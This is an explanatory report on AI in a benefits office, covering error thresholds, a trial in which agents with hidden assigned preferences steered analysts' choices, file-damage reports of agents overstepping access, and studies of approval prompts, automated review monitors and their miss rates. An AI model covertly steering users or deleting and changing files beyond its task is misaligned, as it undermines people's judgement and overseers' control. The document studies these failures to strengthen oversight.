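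These two figures come from a simulation in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier white ones until the gap closed. The researchers also tried the more practical remedy of changing the target. They trained new models on the same patients' data and varied only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84%.

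An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which the algorithm had not been trained to predict. The benefits office could do the same by having a senior officer investigate 200 randomly chosen refusals from scratch each year, whether or not the claimants appealed. If the wrongful refusals cluster among people who rarely appeal, the stand-in is the cause.

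### Pricing the errors

Even a system with a good target usually produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the office refuses a claim. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *p* be the probability that a claimant is ineligible, *C_R* the cost of a wrongful refusal and *C_G* the cost of a wrongful grant. Refusing does harm only if the claimant was eligible after all, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_R*. Granting does harm only if the claimant was ineligible, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_G*. Refusing is the better choice when

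*(1 − p) × C_R < p × C_G*

Adding *p* × *C_R* to both sides gives *C_R* < *p* × (*C_R* + *C_G*), so the office should refuse only if

*p > C_R ÷ (C_R + C_G)*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 0.9. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would put the threshold for a conviction at 10/11, or about 0.91.

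Moving the threshold can make a system less accurate and still reduce harm. Suppose the office's 4% error rate comes from a threshold of 0.5, and that the system gives 500 of the month's claims a probability of being ineligible between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the office refuses all 500, including 150 from eligible people. At 0.9, it grants all 500 and pays 350 people who don't qualify. The system's total number of wrong recommendations rises from 400 to 600. But if a wrongful refusal does as much harm as nine wrongful grants, the harm from these 500 claims falls from the equivalent of 1,350 wrongful grants to 350.

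A supplier who tunes the system for the highest accuracy has therefore treated the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. An auditor can work backwards from the threshold to find how the two mistakes were weighted. A threshold of *t* implies that a wrongful refusal is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrongful grant, so a threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of four to one. The auditor can then ask the head of the office whether she would defend that ratio in public.

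The formula has two weaknesses. It works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the claims scored at 0.9 are ineligible. It also treats all wrongful refusals as equally harmful, though losing a month's benefit is far worse for a family with no savings than for one with some. The office could set different thresholds for different groups of claimants, but would have to justify each one. A language model that answers only "grant" or "refuse" is harder to control, because it also trades one error off against the other but gives the office no number to inspect or adjust.

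### Who has a say, and when to look again

Choosing a ratio of one, four or nine is a political decision, and claimants, taxpayers and ministers will probably disagree about it. Statisticians can estimate how many refused claimants fall behind on their rent and how much of the money paid in error the office gets back, but no amount of data can determine how to weigh one against the other.

Designers can build such disagreement into the system. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh that passes donated food to local groups. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients each helped to build a model of how they would rank the groups that could receive a donation. For each new donation, the system counted each model's ranking as a vote. A benefits office has less freedom, because legislators have already decided who qualifies. It could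 still ask claimants' organisations and its own officers to propose a ratio, and it could publish the ratio it adopts and the name of the person who chose it.

The office should also set a date for reviewing the goal, because a bad stand-in may go unnoticed. The hospitals' cost predictions stayed accurate while the programme overlooked sick people. A change in the law, a run of successful appeals or any sign that people are adapting to the measure should bring the review forward. For example, if managers reward officers for having few decisions overturned, officers may start granting whatever a well-represented claimant asks for, and the number of appeals will no longer reflect mistakes.

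### Do people keep the role when an AI advises them?

All of this assumes that people make the choices themselves, but a manager who has to pick a measure of wrongful refusals may well ask an AI agent for help. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

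Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper that accompanied Anthropic's October 2026 post. They gave a dataset from a fictional farming cooperative to 50 professional analysts who practised causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing caused another. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating how much an advisory service had helped the farms that signed up for it.

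The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and discontinue it otherwise. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), the board did not say what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices to reach a recommendation, each of which could move the estimate by several percentage points.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
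|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield for each unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustments for other differences |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

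A coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying anything, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of the analysts guessed that the agent had an assigned preference.

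The analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. The agent's preference moved it by 17 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard (p = 0.069). If the preference made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions to predict whether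 each analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Choosing the measure and the method strongly influences the conclusion, as the hospitals' use of cost also shows.

The analysts left most of this out of their own accounts. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This needn't be dishonest, since a good argument remains good whoever makes it first. People are also poor at reporting what has influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which manipulated prices in property listings influenced estate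 agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it.

### How much the trial proves

Both options were defensible, so when the analysts followed the agent, as they did in 86% of their decisions, they were not making commission errors or showing automation bias. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent usually gave its view before they gave theirs, so many probably had no opinion to abandon. The trial is evidence that the coin, rather than the analysts, settled most of the questions.

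Following an adviser can also leave people worse off when one option really is better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. More than three-quarters of the participants still called these advisers helpful. Claude, by contrast, had instructions to be honest, and in the trial it influenced people mainly by arguing for one side and leaving out the other.

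An agent can also favour certain options when nobody assigns it a preference. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use the same model would push everyone the same way. If ten benefits offices each commissioned a separate evaluation of their systems, the results could look like agreement among ten experts while largely reflecting one model's default choices.

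The trial also produced results that favour AI assistance. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. However, this comparison does not appear to have been randomised. According to 新智元, 61 analysts took part and 11 chose to work without AI. The percentages would then amount to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or willingness to put in effort. The agent probably did prevent some errors, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how many.

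The study was only partly preregistered, because 17 of the participants had already started when the researchers filed their analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives a striking result. The late filing matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to depend on a subtle choice of method, but it gives more reason for caution about the smaller effects.

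The study's other limits affect how well its result applies to normal work. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and an agent without that instruction might mention the alternatives more often. The study used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and KIberblick notes that almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A benefits manager with twenty years in the job might resist the agent more. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

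Expertise did seem to help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent to do a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more of the test completed more of it, but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and check the agent's output. The sample is small, but the difference between the two studies is plausible. Experts can spot the mistakes in an invalid solution, but when both options are sound there is no mistake to spot, so they have to remember that there was a choice to make.

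### Why people can make most of the plans and still follow the agent

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), seems to point the other way. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions involving about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

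The study covers far more people than the trial, and they were doing their own work. But its classifier uses a transcript to identify who stated a decision, while the trial randomised the agent's preference and so could measure how that preference affected the decision. Suppose a manager tells an agent to count wrongful refusals by successful appeals because the agent argued for that measure earlier. A reader of the transcript could reasonably credit the decision to her, but randomising the agent's preference might have shown that she would have chosen the other measure just as readily if the agent had argued for it.

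The programmers and analysts also started from different positions. A programmer who opens Claude Code usually knows what she wants to build, and the most important planning decision may be what led her to open it. The analysts in the trial received their question from an imaginary board in an unfamiliar industry, so they had less reason to hold a view on whether big farms should count for more. It makes sense that people would keep control of the goals they bring and defer to the AI on questions that come up only after the work has begun.

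People can easily mistake those later questions for technical ones. In the benefits office, a manager may decide to find out whether the system treats seasonal workers fairly, and leave the agent to decide who counts as a seasonal worker and what to compare their refusals with. Although the manager has formally set the goal, the answer may depend more on how the agent chose to measure fairness.

In Anthropic's study, users made 70% of the planning decisions on average and the agent made the rest, but the split varied a good deal. Where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions for each instruction, compared with about eight where the user kept control of execution. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use and in which people presumably make fewer of the decisions. It also relied on a model to judge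 who decided what, although Anthropic found that this model's judgements agreed with a stronger model's in most sessions.

### Keeping the choice with people

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents should make the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Users can already do much the same themselves. KIberblick suggests writing down one's own leaning before the first prompt and asking the agent for the best argument against it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests adding an instruction to the file an agent reads at the start of each job, telling it to list the choices it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

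The trial did not test any of these remedies, since every agent in it argued for one side, but some analysts had already taken a position before the agent argued with them. These analysts gave way in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 86% agreement overall. They were not a random group, so they may have been more stubborn to begin with. On this evidence, writing down a view first probably helps, but not enough for a manager to rely on it alone.

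The evidence from related problems is firmer. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing, has reduced over-reliance in experiments on questions with right answers. Thinking of reasons against a number has also reduced its influence on people's judgments. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price. The price had less effect on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong. However, those experts came up with the reasons themselves. A manager who reads an agent's objections may take them less seriously, and the agent may choose weak ones.

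Another remedy is to run the analysis in every defensible way, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations, which would take an analyst about three working days at 90 minutes each, the median time without AI. An agent could run them all in very little time, which makes this remedy practical. If 15 of the 16 estimates clear the board's 3% to 4% threshold, it hardly matters who chose the method. If only seven do, the board has to define productivity before anyone can answer its question. People still have to draw up the list of options themselves, or at least add to it, because the agent could leave out a reasonable one.

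An office doesn't have time to take such care over every choice. KIberblick reports the researchers' advice that organisations decide in advance which decisions need someone's own judgement, and allow time for them. In the benefits office, those would include how to measure a wrongful refusal and what ratio to set between the two errors. The manager can leave the format of the monthly report to the agent. She would write down her choices and reasons before opening the agent, then keep that note with any later version. If the two differ, a colleague can ask what changed her mind.

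## Setting limits on what the AI may do without asking

A limit rules out some of the ways an AI agent could achieve its goal, and it holds even when breaking it would serve that goal. Suppose the benefits office gives an agent the job of clearing its backlog. The agent fetches records, writes to claimants, updates files and schedules payments, and it could clear hundreds of claims in a minute by refusing everyone whose payslips are late. The manager could discourage this by penalizing wrongful refusals more heavily, but the benefit of clearing a big enough backlog might still outweigh the penalty. A rule that no refusal can go out without an officer's approval applies however large the backlog is.

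Such a rule will sometimes delay a refusal that is plainly right, but it gives the office some protection against its own mistakes in setting the goal.

Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is not enough. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an instruction from the user. In 28 of those cases, a better model would not have helped, because the software had condensed a long session to save space and the instruction was no longer in the model's input. For a limit to be dependable, software outside the model must therefore check each action before it takes effect.

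### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example in the benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The agent may never delete a claimant's file | Also blocks the rare deletion that is right |
| Access rights | The agent can read tax records but can't change them | Does nothing about misuse of what the agent can reach |
| Cap on spending or volume | The agent may send at most 100 letters a day | Lets harm through up to the cap |
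| Required approval | An officer must approve each refusal | Depends on the officer's attention |
| Halting condition | The agent stops if the bank rejects five payments in a row | Takes effect only after something has gone wrong |

People who work with agents already have firm views about what to forbid. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, perhaps because they can often restore what an agent deletes.

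Access rights limit an agent even when nobody notices what it is doing. But an agent can stay within them and still do more than its user wanted. One of the practitioners gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Narrower access would have prevented that. In the file-damage reports, 42% of the harm fell outside the project the agent was working on. But agents often need files from elsewhere to do their jobs, so narrower access can also get in the way.

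A cap limits the damage even when everyone has misjudged the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of software, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped it, but a cap of ten shutdowns an hour would also have limited the damage, without any judgement about whether the command was wise.

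Halting conditions are useful when an agent keeps attempting actions it should not take. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program ends if there is no user to ask. People also need a way to stop an agent themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that two web-browsing agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene during a run. Only 5 of the 30 agents in the index offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions as they happened.

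### Deciding which limit an action needs

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out an order for applying limits. The software first blocks any action on the forbidden list, then allows any action on the low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Checking the forbidden list first prevents a broad permission from overriding a ban, and sending the rest to a person prevents unforeseen actions from going through by default.

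The framework sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do. A third test is how soon anyone would notice a problem, because an action is reversible in practice only if someone spots the problem in time to undo it. The office can recall a wrong payment on the day it goes out, but the claimant may have spent it by the time an audit finds the error.

The file-damage reports show how often these tests fail. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to reverse. In the reports where they could tell when the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% later and 8% not at all. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people rarely report damage they haven't found.

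Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's systems and labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. Half of all the classified actions were in software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of their work. An office that sends letters and money would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

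Whether an action is reversible also depends on how an organisation sets up the work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds every change an agent makes in a separate area until the user accepts it. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. The benefits office could get a similar effect by holding the agent's letters until five o'clock. Reading can't be undone once an agent or an outsider has seen a password, so the file system asks the user before opening sensitive files.

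### Approving each action

The most obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask before every potentially harmful action, but people scrutinize requests less when they have to approve too many. Anthropic's figures suggest that this *approval fatigue* is severe. Early in 2026 the company reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work.

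Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one that would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

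The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its users could do without the prompts. Some of the decline may have occurred because hasty testers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones did. Even so, the catch rate was low from the start, and real users' greater care would have to raise it several times over to make the prompts a reliable safeguard.

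Practitioners describe their own behavior more favorably, but their accounts support the same conclusion. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions, but after many similar requests "I stopped caring". The researchers warn against treating such approvals as a preference, since a person who repeatedly clicks "allow" may be tired or in a hurry rather than satisfied.

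How well a person can judge a request depends heavily on what the prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless until one knows what came before, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In the benefits office, a manager might let the agent email the auditor but forbid it to share individual claimants' records. If the agent asks to send the auditor a spreadsheet that contains those records, the officer can't tell that from the request.

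The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last screen presented the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of what the action would do. People who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than people who saw the short description, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

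Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because each screen had only 20 users. The median decision also took longer with the consequence screen, at 33 seconds compared with 16 for the short description. An officer can spend that long on a few requests but not on hundreds a day.

### From approving to interrupting

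Users tend to rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something needs attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, reports that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

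The reasons for interrupting support The Decoder's caution. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were steering the work, which is useful but is little evidence of whether they would catch a harmful action. Interrupting also works only on actions that take time. An officer can stop the agent halfway through drafting a long report, but not during a payment that goes through in a second.

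### Rules written beforehand

Standing rules should in principle avoid both problems, because a person decides once, without rushing, and software applies the decision every time. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study run in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

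One group of users had to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed each action and either allowed it or passed it to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules written beforehand |
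|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules got the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

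The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant requested permission when it was about to act, and they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

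Yan can't tell why the rule-writers approved so much more. They saw prompts only in categories they had marked "ask", so the most cautious people, who had chosen "never", were missing from the count. But that can't fully explain the gap, because even counting the actions the "never" rules covered, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an office can't treat its staff's confidence as evidence that a limit works.

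The simulated day had no real consequences, and participants had only four broad categories to work with. They took about eleven minutes on average to finish the whole study, including the questionnaires. The definition of "overreach" was also debatable, since nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would welcome. The experiment is better evidence about broad rules that ordinary users write in a hurry than about rules that an organisation drafts with care. A benefits office that forbids refusals without approval has at least decided in advance, for every officer, when approval is needed.

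### Automated review

In an automated review, a second AI model checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a justification. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

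The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It did less well in an earlier test, missing about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to tidy up, for instance, has not agreed to everything the agent might delete.

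Hossain and colleagues found similar gains with a different design, a monitor that tracks where each file came from and compares the agent's next action with the user's restrictions. When the monitor could block actions, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs designed to provoke them, and the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor needs a full record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't judge, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

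Yan's experiment also contains a result in favour of automated review, which isn't apparent from the headline figures. The model passed ten of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven that were overreach. Users then approved those seven 46% of the time. If the software had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have prevented all the overreach, but also three necessary actions.

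Automated review still has to work within limits that people set. A reviewing model can compare an action with the user's request, but a person has to decide whether the office should ever email a claimant's landlord. Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully examines every action, switching to automated review is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

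### An approvals calculation

Suppose the benefits office's agent takes 6,000 actions a month, of which 600 are irreversible, such as sending payments and refusal letters. Twenty of the 6,000 are harmful, and 18 of those are irreversible. If officers have to approve everything and catch 40% of harmful actions, they stop 8. If the agent asks only about the irreversible actions and the officers, with fewer and better prompts, catch 80% of the harmful ones, they stop about 14 of the 18. The two reversible harmful actions go through, but the office can undo them if somebody notices in time.

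Asking less often stops more harm whenever

*s × c_few > c_all*

where *s* is the share of harmful actions in the group that officers see, *c_few* is their catch rate on that group and *c_all* is their catch rate when they see everything. Here 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72, well above 0.4.

Any of three changes would reverse the result. First, officers might be no more attentive to 600 prompts than to 6,000, and if they caught fewer than 44% of the harmful irreversible actions, asking about everything would be better. Second, fewer of the harmful actions might be irreversible. If only nine of the 20 were, the officers would stop about seven. The same would happen if the office had wrongly put half of the harmful irreversible actions on the low-risk list. Third, officers might catch more than 72% while reviewing everything, though no experiment on agent approvals gives much reason to expect that.

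Both catch rates are generous. At the rate Anthropic measured, officers who saw everything would stop about three harmful actions instead of eight. The 80% rate is also slightly higher than people achieved with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the requests were unsafe. Only 3% of the office's 600 irreversible actions are harmful, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one.

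Asking about everything also takes up officers' time and delays harmless actions. At 30 seconds each, 6,000 prompts take 50 hours a month. If the AI asked only about the 600 irreversible actions, officers could spend five minutes on each in the same 50 hours, enough to open the file. If officers wrongly reject 5% of harmless actions, they hold up about 300 a month when they review everything and about 30 when they review only the irreversible ones.

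An automated reviewer that missed 17% would stop about 17 of the 20 harmful actions and wrongly block about 24 harmless ones. The office could also require officers to approve the irreversible actions, but they would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful actions that the reviewer missed than of harmful actions overall. In Anthropic's test, the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed were mostly harder for people to catch too. People caught only 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the reviewer caught (15%).

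### Signs that a limit is failing

An approval rate close to 100% is the easiest warning sign to measure, but it is also the one most likely to be misread. If 20 of 6,000 actions are harmful, a perfect officer would still approve 99.7%. A high rate is worrying only if the office has reason to think that more of the requests are bad, or if officers also approve known errors placed among the prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts but 61% of plans. This gap is more informative, since it suggests that people do push back when they can see what they are agreeing to.

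The risk is clearer with permanent "always allow" settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and 62% had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission that expired when the job ended would have prevented the later deletion.

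The 290 reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because people report the failures. They also include 83 flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. But they show how prompts fail when people read them. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effect. A request to run a setup script looks the same whether the script installs a font or erases a folder. The benefits office would have the same problem with a prompt that read "Update payment status for batch 114". The officer could make an informed decision if the prompt read "Stop payments to 212 households from Friday; the office can restore them until Thursday at noon".

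## Choosing which cases go to the AI, a person or both

*Routing* means deciding in advance which cases go to the AI, to a person or to both. A rule that sends every refusal to an officer is a simple form of routing, since it sorts claims by how much harm a mistake would do. The benefits office could also sort claims by who is more likely to decide them correctly. To do that, it has to use the same claims to measure how accurate the system is alone, how accurate officers are alone, and how accurate officers are when they can see the system's recommendation.

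### Three measurements on the same cases

Leaving out one of these measurements can be badly misleading. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual references, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. A hospital that hadn't measured the model alone might conclude that it had little to offer.

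A person and an AI show *augmentation* when they do better together than the person does alone, and *synergy* when they also do better than the AI does alone.

*augmentation = score together − score of the person alone*

*synergy = score together − the higher of the two scores alone*

In the physicians' trial, augmentation was about 2 points and synergy was about −14.

The right test depends on whether the organisation may automate decisions. If the law requires a person to decide every claim, the office can't use the system alone, so augmentation is enough to justify buying it. If the office may automate some claims, it should look for synergy, because an officer who makes the system's answers worse adds expense and reduces accuracy. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recommends the full three-way comparison for medical AI, and a check on patients' outcomes where relevant.

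### How combinations have performed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three measurements. Because the experiments scored people in different ways, the paper converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their average). If officers' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

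| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows matter most for routing. AI advice tended to improve decisions when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better.

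Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks that used the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

A rough calculation suggests that, with the hotel reviews, people often chose the wrong answer when they and the AI disagreed. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the two would disagree on nearly half of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about seven of every ten disagreements. To finish at 69% overall, people must have picked the correct side in only about six in ten. With the birds, people's own answers would be right in about six of every ten disagreements, yet they picked the correct side in nearly nine.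 The errors probably overlapped somewhat, so these figures are approximate, but they fit Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

Human review is unlikely to make a very accurate system safer, because the officers reviewing its decisions will usually be less accurate than the system.

Synergy also varied by task, from −0.27 where people chose among fixed options to +0.19 where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

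In more than 95% of the systems these experiments tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task beforehand. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps.

The pattern persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 work, estimates augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. The augmentation estimate uses 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 of them also had a measurement of the AI alone. For most of the comparisons, we therefore can't tell whether involving a person was better than using the AI alone.

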